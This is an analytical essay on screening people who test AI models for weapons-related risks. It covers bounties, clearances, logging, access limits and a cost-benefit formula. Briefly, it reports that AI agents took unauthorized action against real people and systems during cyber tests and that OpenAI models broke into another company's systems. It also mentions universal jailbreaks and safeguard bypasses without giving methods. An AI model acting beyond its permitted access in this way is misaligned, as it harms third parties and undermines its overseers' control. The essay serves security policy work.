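The best-known recent incidents in AI testing resulted from the test setup and the models' behavior, not insider misuse. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models reached real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. UK AISI reported a separate incident in which AI agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations during a routine cyber test. Screening the testers probably wouldn't have prevented any of these incidents.

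Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers misuse by outside users between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Bettelheim and Owens, it includes five possible attempts to use Claude in ways that could support biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that make dangerous viruses more capable. Anthropic said it was hard to judge what such users intended. These cases show that some people want this kind of help, but not whether evaluators are trustworthy.

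Even if no uplift evaluator has ever misused their access, that would prove very little. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people have each held sensitive access for a year. If 1 in 10,000 evaluators misuses it each year, there would be a 90% chance of seeing no cases. A clean record would rule out a rate of 1 in 100, but a rate of 3 in 1,000 would still be barely plausible.

That calculation assumes that every case becomes public. An employer might never notice that someone had copied a set of questions, or might dismiss the person quietly to avoid publicity and protect the test. If only half the cases became public, the highest plausible rate would double to about 6 in 1,000.

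The record is also short. Anthropic ran its small laboratory pilot in 2024, and the largest laboratory trial took place in summer 2025. Anyone who kept a graded plan from either year has had little time to misuse it, and evaluators who tested weaker models had less worth keeping. The number of people with access may also grow. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's evidence on Mythos 5.1, wants the company to run larger evaluations with human participants, which would measure the danger better but require trusting more people with the material.

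## How are evaluators vetted today?

The published checks on people who test AI models for biological risk mostly cover who they are, where they work and what they know. A nondisclosure agreement then forbids them from sharing what they learn. Testing for nuclear risk is stricter, because government staff have done some of it in a classified environment. Companies may also run checks that they don't publish.

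### OpenAI's biological bug bounty

A bug bounty pays outsiders to find weaknesses in a product and report them privately. OpenAI has offered one for its biological safeguards since July 2025. Participants look for a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that gets a model to answer every one of a fixed set of questions it should refuse.

The first round, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), covered ChatGPT agent. OpenAI wanted people with experience in AI red-teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. It sent invitations to "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers," and anyone else could apply with their name, affiliation, a brief summary of their track record and a 150-word plan. Successful applicants and their collaborators needed a ChatGPT account and had to sign a nondisclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and their communications.

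OpenAI used the same mix of invitations and applications for its *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). In July 2026, it turned the bounty into an ongoing private program and doubled the top reward (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants now give their name, affiliation and experience, and people who applied to the GPT-5.5 round don't have to apply again.

| Announced | Model | Challenge | Top reward |
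|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Ten biological and chemical questions | $25,000 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten biological and chemical questions | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Five biological questions | $25,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later models, plus GPT-5.5 until July 27 | A set biological challenge | $50,000 |

The announcements of July 2025 and April 2026 don't explain how people got onto the vetted list. They may have worked for OpenAI before, or someone may have recommended them.

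The timetables suggest that OpenAI checked new applicants only lightly. Testing of ChatGPT agent began 12 days after applications opened, and testing of GPT-5 began the day after applications closed. A Security Risk Assessment, which is only one part of the screening at a Tier 1 laboratory, takes one to a few months. OpenAI may have let some people in later, but a new applicant who started on time can't have gone through anything like that screening.

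### What can an application form reveal?

A name and an affiliation help a company confirm that an applicant is a real person whom others can vouch for. The company can then search court records, look for professional misconduct and call the employer, but it can't search the terrorist watchlist.

Experience is mainly evidence of skill, not trustworthiness. Bruce Ivins, the Army researcher who the FBI concluded had mailed the 2001 anthrax letters, could have listed an excellent affiliation and more than 20 years of relevant experience. A history of finding weaknesses and reporting them responsibly is better evidence, because it shows how someone behaved when they had information they could have sold. But a working attack on a leading model's biological safeguards may be worth much more than anything they found before.

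None of these answers would reveal large debts, a threat against the applicant's family, or a grudge that develops six months later. People can now stay in the program while the models become more capable, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention checking participants again.

The nondisclosure agreement gives participants a reason to keep quiet, but OpenAI can't tell from it whether they will. It probably works well on a security researcher with a career and savings to lose, but it would do little to stop someone planning a biological attack, who would already be risking a long prison sentence. A court can award damages for a leaked jailbreak but can't undo the leak. The agreement could also stop an honest participant from warning the public about a weakness that OpenAI was slow to fix.

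Still, light screening makes more sense for the bounty than for most other evaluations. Participants attack a publicly available model, so OpenAI can't stop rejected applicants from attacking it anyway. Rejection mainly keeps them from seeing the official questions and removes their financial incentive to report what they find. Suppose a strict background check led 10 of 50 applicants to withdraw, and one of those 10 would have found a working attack. OpenAI would lose that report, and the weakness would remain for someone else to find.

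This argument doesn't apply to an evaluator who receives a model with its safeguards turned off or a set of graded plans, because the public can't get those by opening an account.

### Staff, contractors and government testers

Developers describe their other evaluators mainly by their qualifications. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, for example, describes chemical and biological testing of Claude Mythos 5.1 by expert red-teamers, along with an exercise that paired PhD-level biologists with AI experts. It doesn't mention how the company vetted these people, though a product launch is unlikely to include that information.

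A model report would be a better place to describe vetting, but the main proposed standard for such reports doesn't cover it either. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which drew on consultations with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, sets out what a developer should publish about its chemical and biological benchmarks. If people graded the answers, the report should describe who they were and how often they agreed. If people took the test for comparison with the model, it should describe how they were recruited. These details help readers decide whether to believe a result. No item in the standard's summary checklist covers background checks, so a developer could satisfy the whole checklist without disclosing whether anyone had vetted the graders.

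This makes a developer's silence hard to interpret. A company that runs thorough checks might leave them out because nobody asked, or because the details would help someone evade them. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details about the tests themselves to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from it. A developer could disclose its vetting in the same way.

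Studies that recruit many participants report some screening, but it may reveal little about whether those participants can be trusted. Amazon and Nemesys Insights checked registrants by hand for their trial, mainly to confirm that they qualified as non-experts. Someone who knows very little biology can pass that check even if they would be willing to sell a transcript.

Anthropic found participants for its weapons-planning trials through Sepal AI and Mercor. When one company recruits the participants and another provides the model, each may assume the other has checked them. Two FBI-led task forces made the same kind of mistake about Nidal Hasan's emails. A contract can prevent this by naming who does the checks and who receives the results.

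Government testers go through at least the ordinary checks for public employees. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, and federal employees normally undergo a background investigation that depends on how sensitive their position is. UK AISI is part of a British government department, whose civil servants have to pass a baseline check of their identity, right to work, recent employment and unspent criminal convictions. Neither check is a personnel reliability program or settles what an institute should require from an outside biologist who helps with one test. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names both institutes among the company's biosecurity partners but doesn't discuss how they vet their staff.

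### Nuclear testing in a Top Secret environment

Nuclear specialists have tested AI models under much tighter control. In April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, and it later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a Top Secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*.

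Working in a Top Secret environment normally requires a Top Secret clearance or the Energy Department's equivalent, so the government would have investigated the testers before they tested Claude there. By contrast, a bounty participant can start after completing a short form and providing a signature.

The arrangement also limited how many people needed a clearance. Anthropic describes how NNSA staff tested its models in a secure environment for a year, then listed signs that a conversation might be about building a nuclear weapon, at a classification level that let them share the list with the company. Anthropic's staff used the list to build a filter that separates worrying conversations from harmless ones. To test the filter, they generated hundreds of artificial prompts and sent the results to NNSA, which checked each label. This meant NNSA could keep its most sensitive knowledge to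 itself without Anthropic having to hand over its users' conversations.

In this preliminary test, the filter caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It made some mistakes with real users, such as flagging conversations about Middle East news. Even so, the company got a usable safeguard without learning everything the testers knew.

Anthropic did not disclose what the pilot tests found, so outsiders can't judge whether the testers asked good questions or whether Claude gave them anything dangerous.

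### Why can't biology copy the nuclear rules?

Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone creates it, whether that person works in a government laboratory or is a student who derived it independently. Most other secrets become classified only when the government acts.

The best-known test of this rule came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how to build a hydrogen bomb. The writer, Howard Morland, had assembled it from public information and from interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it presented certain concepts together for the first time. A court granted a preliminary injunction against publication, but its decision doesn't bind other courts.

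A language model can also combine public facts in new ways. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that produced instructions for a nuclear bomb might well be communicating secret information under the Act. If people can extract the information from an open-weight model, all or part of the model might be secret from the day its developer trained it.

An evaluator could therefore end up with a nuclear secret on their laptop even if every fact in it came from a library. The Act's criminal penalties for sharing or receiving such information apply only if the person intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe that someone will use the information to do so. Even an honest evaluator may be at risk, because Zhang and Henderson point out that the judge in the *Progressive* case apparently inferred a reason to believe from the harm the article could do. A careful company would rather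 have government specialists ask these questions somewhere they can legally keep the answers.

Biology and chemistry have no equivalent rule. The government can classify biological information that it owns, produces or controls, such as the results of a secret defense project. It generally can't classify what a private company's evaluator learns by questioning the company's own model. Helping someone build a biological weapon is a crime, and export controls may restrict what an evaluator can send abroad, but neither makes the information classified.

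There are good reasons for the difference. Doctors and vaccine researchers need to know how dangerous pathogens work, and much of that knowledge is in published journals. A rule that made every dangerous fact about a virus secret as soon as it was discovered could turn an ordinary hospital laboratory into a classified site.

The government therefore doesn't automatically vet evaluators. People can get a security clearance only if they need access to classified information, so a company can't request one for a biologist who will see its unclassified test questions. It can recruit people who already have clearances, such as some defense contractors' staff, but that would rule out most foreign scientists and many academics. Otherwise, the company has to choose its own checks.

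### RAND's 2024 study without clearances

RAND, an American research organization that does a lot of defense work, ran one of the first large red-team studies of AI and biological weapons without using security clearances. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest acknowledged that others had discussed whether such work needed cleared researchers. They stated that "no classified information or security clearances were involved" in the research or in choosing the researchers.

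The participants did work that many people would consider sensitive. Fifteen small teams each played a malicious group, such as a doomsday cult or a terrorist faction. They had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to plan a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models and guidance on jailbreaking it. Eight specialists then scored each plan, four for its biology and four for its security and operations.

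RAND protected the work in other ways. All research took place on a protected network with data safeguards, and the teams could reach the models only through a special chat interface. The report also omits details that could help an attacker. The authors describe no background checks in their account of how they chose the teams, but the statement about clearances doesn't rule out checks that RAND runs on its own employees.

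The study is a better guide to what vetting was normal in 2023 than to what vetting would be sensible now. It used models from the summer of that year, and plans written with them were not statistically significantly more viable than plans written without them. A dishonest participant would have gained little from the models beyond what the internet already offered. Anthropic has since judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which makes the same approach to vetting harder to defend today.

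It does show that researchers could produce a useful study of a dangerous subject without cleared staff. The teams needed strategists and people who knew biology or language models, and requiring clearances would have made the teams harder to assemble.

### How do companies check approved users?

Companies have published more about how they check customers who want less restricted models than about how they vet evaluators. These customers use the models for research rather than evaluation, but some of the risks are similar.

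Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same model as Anthropic's publicly available Claude Fable 5.2, with looser safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic limits access to vetted organizations, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and life scientists apply through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. The program adjusts the biological safeguards for professional research and leaves the others in place. By default, Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse. This resembles the monitoring in a reliability program, except that the company monitors conversations rather than the person.

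The most detailed terms come from OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which covers the company's main models. An organization has to prove its identity and describe a research purpose that fits its mission. The contract also asks it to confirm that it has several protections against insiders:

- policies on misconduct and ways to report it, such as an anonymous channel
- regular reviews of who has access
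- separation of duties, so that no one person controls a sensitive process
- background checks "where appropriate"
- a named person responsible for monitoring and responding to insider threats

The organization must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorized access. It also agrees to cover certain costs if someone using its access breaks the terms, so its managers have a financial reason to take the promises seriously. OpenAI can demand more documents or end the access at any time.

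These terms come closer to a personnel reliability program than anything OpenAI has announced for its bounty. But the organization mostly vouches for itself, and OpenAI doesn't promise any inspections. "Where appropriate" could mean criminal checks on everyone or on no one, and a named person may have little time for the job.

| Program | Who applies | What the company considers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biological bounty | Individuals and teams | Name, affiliation, experience |
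| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organizations | Identity, purpose, protections against insiders |
| OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program | Selected institutions with existing contracts | Governance, biosafety, security, intended use |
| OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense | Organizations and research teams | Team, plan, biosecurity, access controls |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals and organizations | Verification developed with the US government |

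OpenAI's more specialized programs also vet mainly institutions. Under OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, approved institutions get more detailed answers about research that could be helpful or harmful, but the models still block anything associated with weaponization. OpenAI's *GPT‑Rosalind* describes a separate model built for the life sciences and requires an eligibility review before an organization's own software can access it directly. Defensive projects can apply for free use through OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, whose form has sections on responsible use, biosecurity, and security and access controls.

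People at "vetted" organizations can have undergone very different levels of screening. The early partners for GPT-Rosalind include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which does nuclear weapons work and has many staff with clearances, and Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which builds tools to screen DNA orders. Both may deserve access, but a scientist at Livermore has probably faced much closer scrutiny than one at a small company. OpenAI accepts qualified applicants from around the world, so some will come from places where criminal records are hard to obtain.

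When a developer approves an institution, it also trusts the people that institution lets in. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a discounted plan under which the company verifies the head of a laboratory, who can then add other researchers. Anthropic may not have verified those researchers itself. The stakes are lower here because the plan limits biologists and chemists to less capable models, but the same problem would arise if a developer approved an evaluation firm and let it choose its own graders.

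Customers have to promise more about insiders than red-teamers do, which seems odd because red-teamers may see the model with far fewer safeguards. One explanation is that a company can choose a few evaluators personally and watch them work, while it may have thousands of customers it has never met. That is a reasonable defense for OpenAI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, in which two leading experts worked in a secure environment. It is weaker for a trial with hundreds of participants, whom the developer knows no better than it knows its customers.

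### What would new laws require?

Proposals to regulate AI have concentrated on what companies must test and report. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers liable for mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons that their models helped create. The governor vetoed it. Such liability might lead a company to screen its evaluators more carefully, but it wouldn't establish which checks the company should use.

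State rules could also conflict with federal law. Zhang and Henderson argue that the Atomic Energy Act may already give the federal government exclusive authority over nuclear information, which would override part of a bill like California's. The Act is a nuclear statute, so it wouldn't by itself prevent a state from setting rules for people who test biological capabilities.

Zhang and Henderson want the federal government to publish clear thresholds and a process for evaluating models that might reveal nuclear secrets. They point out that informal conversations with officials may work for a few large companies but not for smaller ones. A small developer might have no cleared staff and no partner at NNSA, and might not discover the problem until its model gave a worrying answer.

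The SAFE AI Act, a late-2026 discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). These evaluators would presumably be federal employees or contractors, who must pass federal vetting for their positions. Vetting for high-risk positions can take about seven months, so the first evaluators might start late. The companies' own red-teamers, testing the same models, would face only the checks their employers chose, unless Congress extended the vetting requirement to them.

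## Which measures would suit evaluators, and at what price?

Since no law sets the checks for most evaluators, a company can choose anything from a call to a former employer to a yearly interview with a psychologist. Four policies cover most of that range, and each costs more than the one before. The company can also limit what evaluators are able to take, which helps even if it has misjudged them.

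### Ordinary hiring checks

The lightest policy treats evaluators like other staff. The employer confirms their identity, degrees and past jobs, calls people who have worked with them and has them sign a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI asks for about this much, or less, from applicants to its biological bounty.

The best argument for stopping there is that nobody has shown that more intrusive checks are better at finding dangerous people. Ordinary checks are also quick, and few good applicants will refuse them. According to NSABB's minutes, participants at the 2009 consultation on pathogen laboratories suggested that job performance might be a better guide than measures of personal reliability. An employer gets that evidence for free. If a grader keeps copying answers to a personal laptop after a warning, the employer learns more about that person's reliability than it would from a credit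 report.

Ordinary checks don't depend on what a person will be able to do in the job. Someone who grades harmless chemistry answers would get the same checks as someone who spends three months with a model whose safeguards are off. The checks also end when the job starts.

### Checks that scale with access

A company could instead screen people more closely if they could do more damage. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article about foreign employees at American AI companies, proposes three levels. For most staff, the company would check only immigration status and government lists. It would look more closely at the foreign contacts of people who use unreleased models or run chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear evaluations. The few who could disable a model's safeguards or move its weights, the files that make up the trained model, would face the strictest review,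 which would cover money problems and continue after hiring.

The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, part of a draft standard for protecting AI systems from the most capable foreign states, sets out five levels of screening. Companies would repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. The standard's *Security Architecture Overview* describes vetting that starts with baseline checks and ends with interviews of the person and their references. The task force had people with access to model weights in mind, so an evaluator who only types questions into a model would probably need one of the lower levels.

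Every federal employee, contractor and service member already goes through some vetting, according to RAND, and clearances are only one of four kinds of vetting decision. Smaller institutions can vet people too. Under a template from Sandia National Laboratories (2025), a laboratory keeps signed consent for a background check, training records and the findings of regular reviews. Reviewers check whether the person is still reliable and whether they still need access. The need for access is much easier to judge.

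This policy directs spending to where the possible harm is greatest and leaves most evaluators alone. Its weak point is the review of foreign contacts. The Just Security article borrows the idea from export rules, which cover regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their nationals, and business or financial ties there. A Chinese-born virologist who visits her parents every summer would have such contacts, but foreign ties are weak evidence of danger. The article cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, so a company that applied the rule strictly could lose much of its talent.

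Employment law also restricts screening. If a California employer pays an outside firm to investigate someone's character, it must tell the person what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let them request a copy of the report. A counterintelligence specialist told the Senate that companies can't run useful foreign-influence checks under those rules, because they shouldn't show such an assessment to the candidate. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive findings and give the company only a recommendation. The company would then have no sensitive findings to disclose, but evaluators couldn't see the findings to correct any mistakes.

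### Clearances for selected roles

Government investigators can consult intelligence files that companies can't. The SL5 Task Force thinks a formal partnership with the government would give the strongest assurance, but says this might require new legal authority. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with willing AI companies. The government's help may include "assisting with personnel vetting," though the memorandum doesn't guarantee anyone a clearance.

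Clearances make the most sense when the test uses classified knowledge, as in the Energy Department's nuclear work with Anthropic. Testers already need a clearance to use that knowledge, and it helps them ask better questions.

The case for clearances is much weaker in unclassified biology. NSABB judged them to be expensive and slow, and thought they would probably be a major obstacle to select-agent research at universities. AI models also change faster than the government investigates applicants. A scientist who applied for a Top Secret clearance in early April 2026 to test GPT-5.5 would, at the average speed, have received it around the start of December, when OpenAI had already moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra.

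Some people couldn't take part even if they passed vetting. Under the export rules for military technology, the government's policy is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals. Just Security concludes that companies may have to keep these employees out of tests designed to draw weapons information from a model, while letting them use models for other work.

### A full reliability program

The strictest policy would copy the personnel reliability programs for nuclear weapons, with medical records, psychological interviews and a duty to report changes. Its costs would add to those of a security clearance, which the military's nuclear program also requires.

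This is the only one of the four policies that would closely monitor a person's health and state of mind for as long as they had access. A background check repeated every 18 months could miss a breakdown or a drinking problem that began and ended in between. Speakers at NSABB's April 2009 meeting thought the board had dismissed such programs too quickly, noting that its draft report never mentioned examining 50 years of military experience. They also argued that, with so few incidents to study, a lack of evidence doesn't show that the programs fail. The same argument applies to AI evaluators, who have an even shorter record.

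Another speaker replied that secrets hadn't necessarily been safer where the Defense Department had tried such programs. The board itself thought medical examinations were sometimes justified for safety but went beyond personnel reliability.

A full program would suit evaluators even less than it suits scientists who work with pathogens. Questioning a chatbot doesn't require the physical fitness needed to work in a sealed suit. An evaluator may also be a contractor who works from home for a week, with no supervisor nearby, and whose job would end long before an annual psychological review. Even at its highest level, the overview of the SL5 standard describes interviews and close monitoring of what people do on the company's systems, but doesn't mention medical or psychological tests.

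### When does screening pay for itself?

A simple test can compare these policies. Screening one evaluator for a year is worth the price if:

p × s × H > c + w × v

On the left, p is the chance that the evaluator attempts misuse during the year, s is the share of attempts that the screening prevents, and H is the expected extra harm from an attempt that nobody prevents. On the right, c is the cost per person, w is the share of evaluators the company loses because of the screening, and v is the value of each lost evaluator's work beyond what the company pays for it. The lost evaluators include harmless people who fail the screening and people who refuse it.

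Suppose that 1 in 10,000 contractors with a safeguards-off model attempts misuse each year, and that an attempt nobody stops has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $10 billion disaster that wouldn't have happened otherwise. H is then $100 million, and the expected harm from each contractor is $10,000 a year, so even a perfect screen would be worth at most $10,000 per contractor each year.

A scaled background check that prevents 15% of attempts would be worth $1,500. If it costs $500 and has a 1 in 100 chance of driving away a contractor whose work is worth an extra $50,000, its total expected cost is $1,000, so the check is worthwhile. The table shows the same calculation for all four policies, using only invented figures.

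| Policy | Attempts prevented (s) | Cost per person (c) | Evaluators lost (w) | Total cost | Benefit | H needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hiring checks | 5% | $100 | 0% | $100 | $500 | $20 million |
| Scaled background checks | 15% | $500 | 1% | $1,000 | $1,500 | $67 million |
| Clearance | 25% | $5,000 | 10% | $10,000 | $2,500 | $400 million |
| Full reliability program | 35% | $8,000 | 30% | $23,000 | $3,500 | $660 million |

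The last column makes the stricter policies look better than they are, because it compares each one with doing nothing. On these figures, if a company already runs scaled background checks, a clearance would prevent another 10% of attempts, a benefit worth $1,000, but would cost another $9,000. H would have to reach $900 million before the extra spending made sense. It would be that high if an unprevented attempt had a 9% chance of causing the $10 billion disaster, which is far-fetched for the models in the published trials but may not be for later ones.

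The answer depends mostly on p and H, which nobody knows. A company can get a price for c, and it can estimate w by asking its evaluators what they would put up with. But p could plausibly be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, and H could be $1 million or $1 billion, so the risk from each evaluator could be anywhere from $1 to $1 million a year. A full reliability program is well worth its price at the top of that range, but at the bottom even calling a reference costs more than it saves.

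The share of attempts prevented is also uncertain, because nobody has measured it for any of these policies. If a full program stopped 1% of attempts instead of 35%, its benefit in the table would fall to $100.

Losing evaluators can cost more than checking them. Those losses account for $15,000 of the full program's $23,000 cost. If nobody left, the program would break even at an H of about $230 million.

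An evaluator's work could also be worth much more than $50,000, because finding a flaw before release may prevent a disaster. Suppose that 1 evaluator in 200 finds a flaw and that fixing it avoids $100 million of expected harm. Each evaluator's work is then worth $500,000 on average, so losing 1 in 100 costs $5,000 per person, and the scaled background check would cost more than it saves. Screening could therefore make the public less safe even if it caught some dangerous people.

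The test also leaves out who bears the costs and who bears the harm. The company bears nearly all the costs on the right, while most of the harm on the left would fall on the public, so a company that counts only its own losses will screen too little. People may also reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid a catastrophe, as they do when they insure a house.

### Measures that don't judge character

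Screening tries to raise s by judging people correctly. An employer can also lower H, so that a dishonest evaluator can't do much harm.

**Limiting access.** The simplest measure is to give people only the information their task requires. The Frontier Model Forum sorts information from biological evaluations into three tiers. The public can see general methods and main findings, trusted networks can see detailed threat scenarios, and only people who need them for a decision can see specific vulnerabilities and private question sets. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for hazardous biological data, in which approved users bring their code to a secure system and only checked results can leave. An AI company could keep its test questions on a similar system and let graders export scores but no text.

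Most outside evaluators have tested models over the internet. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose that evaluators instead work in the developer's offices, on company devices, under supervision and with checks on what they take out. They say banks and nuclear sites already host inspectors on similar terms. The proposal mainly concerns how companies use AI internally, but the same arrangement would suit evaluators testing a model with its safeguards off.

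Limits like these can replace some screening. If they cut H from $100 million to $20 million, the scaled background check in the table would cost $1,000 but prevent only $300 of harm.

Access restrictions can also stop evaluators from finding problems. When two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems, they couldn't question the model involved or look directly at some of the data. Charnock and colleagues say this limited the investigation. In an earlier test at Anthropic, METR found a flaw that was "highly non-obvious" without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Device policies also can't stop someone from remembering an answer.

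**Splitting tasks.** A company can divide sensitive work so that nobody sees all of it. One grader could judge a plan's steps for obtaining materials and another its laboratory steps, so neither would have a complete corrected plan.

This works well for lists of separate questions but badly for plans, because a mistake in one step can ruin a later step that looks fine by itself. Someone has to read the whole plan to notice this, and that person needs the closest attention. Graders could also combine their parts. Bunn and Sagan report that conspiracies of insiders made up about 10% of the crimes in one database, yet none of the nuclear security experts in a recent survey rated such conspiracies a highly credible threat.

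**Logging.** In most industries, a log records who opened which file. Just Security points out that an AI model can produce sensitive information that was never in a file, so a company needs to record what people ask and what the model answers. Evaluators who know they are being recorded have a reason to follow the rules, and the company has evidence if something leaks.

Red-teamers ask alarming questions as part of their job, so log reviewers would do better to look for work outside the assignment, such as a session at 3 a.m. or a long series of questions about a pathogen that isn't in the test. The logs also contain every dangerous answer in one place, so the people who read them become insiders too. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

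Evaluators have their own objection to monitoring, because a developer that can read their questions could train its next model to pass the same test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explains that a developer may want to watch an evaluation to check that it stays within agreed limits, which can require a detailed view of what the evaluators do. An outside party could hold the logs and open them only after a specific concern, but misuse that nobody suspected would then go unnoticed. State privacy laws may also restrict monitoring. *Open Questions*, the SL5 standard's list of unsettled points, names California and Illinois as places where it may be difficult.

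**Requiring two people.** Nuclear programs don't let anyone work alone with a weapon. NSABB consulted about 200 people in April 2009 and found a "general lack of support" for applying the same rule to select agents, according to its slides. Scientists said the rule took too many resources and was hard to follow in a laboratory with few staff. Many institutions already had people work in pairs, but for safety, so that somebody could help after an accident. Participants thought video cameras might be able to replace the second person.

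These objections partly apply to evaluators. If an evaluator needs 40 hours with a model and a colleague earning $100 an hour has to sit beside them, the rule costs an extra $4,000, which is more than any benefit in the table. A log is much cheaper and serves the same purpose as the camera.

The rule also works differently for information. When two people test a model with its safeguards off, both read its answers, so the rule doubles the number of people who know them, whereas a second person in a pathogen laboratory can see a colleague pocket a vial and gains nothing by watching. Pairs also don't help if someone coerces both people, as the kidnappers did in the Northern Ireland bank robbery.

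Requiring two people for a few actions makes more sense than requiring them for whole sessions. The SL5 standard calls for two approvals before critical operations on the most sensitive models. An evaluation team could require the same before anyone exports a transcript, turns off a safeguard or adds a user. Each approval might take five minutes.

**Ending access promptly.** An evaluator's account should stop working when the test ends. This costs almost nothing. It also protects against outsiders, because stolen login keys can stay valid for months, as Charnock and colleagues note. SecureBio's access to GPT-5.5 lasted about a week. If OpenAI then closed the account, anyone who found the password in May could not have used it.

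Charnock and colleagues also suggest a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor, like the one-year restriction on some senior American bank examiners. This would protect trade secrets but do little to prevent weapons misuse, and it would deter evaluators who move between short contracts.

**Protecting people who report concerns.** Colleagues often notice a problem and say nothing, so evaluators need someone they can safely tell. A speaker at the 2009 meeting asked NSABB to study a system for protecting whistleblowers, and several others wanted NSABB to work out how colleagues would report concerns in practice.

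Contract evaluators risk more than staff do when they report suspected misuse, because a company can decline to hire them again. Their nondisclosure agreements could exempt these reports and name someone outside the project to receive them. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, and unless someone investigates them fairly, evaluators will come to see the reporting channel as a threat.

None of these measures is reliable alone, but several ordinary precautions together are harder to beat than a single impressive one. Bunn and Sagan describe a study in which testers defeated all 120 kinds of tamper-evident seal they examined without detection, in about five minutes on average.

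### Three evaluators, three answers

The right policy depends on the evaluator. The table applies the break-even test for a scaled background check to three people, again with invented figures. It assumes that 1 person in 10,000 attempts misuse and that the check costs $500 and stops 15% of attempts.

| Evaluator | H | Benefit of the check | Share lost (w) | Value of work (v) | Total cost | Does it pay? |
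|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside expert attacking a public model | $1 million | $15 | 10% | $10,000 | $1,500 | No |
| Contractor with a safeguards-off model | $100 million | $1,500 | 1% | $50,000 | $1,000 | Yes |
| Novice in a laboratory study | $5 million | $75 | 10% | $2,000 | $700 | No |

**The outside expert** attacks a model that anyone can use, so turning them away protects almost nothing. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that federal investigators got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. An identity check is enough, and the company needs one anyway to pay the reward.

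The risk increases once the expert finds an attack that works. The best protections then are quick payment, a quick fix and an agreement not to publish until the fix is in place. If the company also gives the expert a version of the model without safeguards, the expert belongs in the same category as the contractor.

**The contractor** is the only one of the three for whom the deeper check is worth its cost on these figures, and only by a small margin. The company could check their identity, work history, criminal record and professional conduct, and ask the government for a watchlist check if it will do one. It should also provide the device, log the sessions, require a second approval for exports and close the account on the last day. For a contractor who spends one week in a supervised room, those controls might lower H enough for ordinary hiring checks to suffice. For a six-month remote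 contractor, the company should keep the deeper check and repeat it if the contract is renewed.

A clearance would be worth considering only if the test used classified information or the model became much more dangerous. Monitoring the contractor's mental health would be hard to justify on any of the figures here.

**The novice** resembles the students in Active Site's trial, who had limited access and worked with harmless materials. Screening all 153 participants with the $500 check would have cost about $76,500 and, on the figures in the table, prevented about $11,500 of expected harm. The researchers would have learned little from it, since few undergraduates have much of a record.

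Heavy screening could also weaken the study. Researchers want to know how much a model helps the kind of person who might misuse it. If they admit only volunteers with spotless records who don't mind an intrusive interview, the comparison between the two groups is still fair, but the result may not apply to other people.

Restricting the model would be cheaper. Researchers could leave the classifiers on for every topic outside the study's tasks, check each participant's identity and cut off anyone who keeps asking about other topics. The trial's staff, who can read all the conversations, probably need more checking than the participants.

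### Who gets to choose the evaluators?

Any screening rule gives someone the power to reject evaluators. If the developer of the model being tested holds that power, it can keep out critics, and a refusal on security grounds is hard to challenge. For example, if a biologist published an embarrassing report about a developer's last model, the developer could refuse to approve them to test the next one, citing a concern about their foreign contacts without explaining further.

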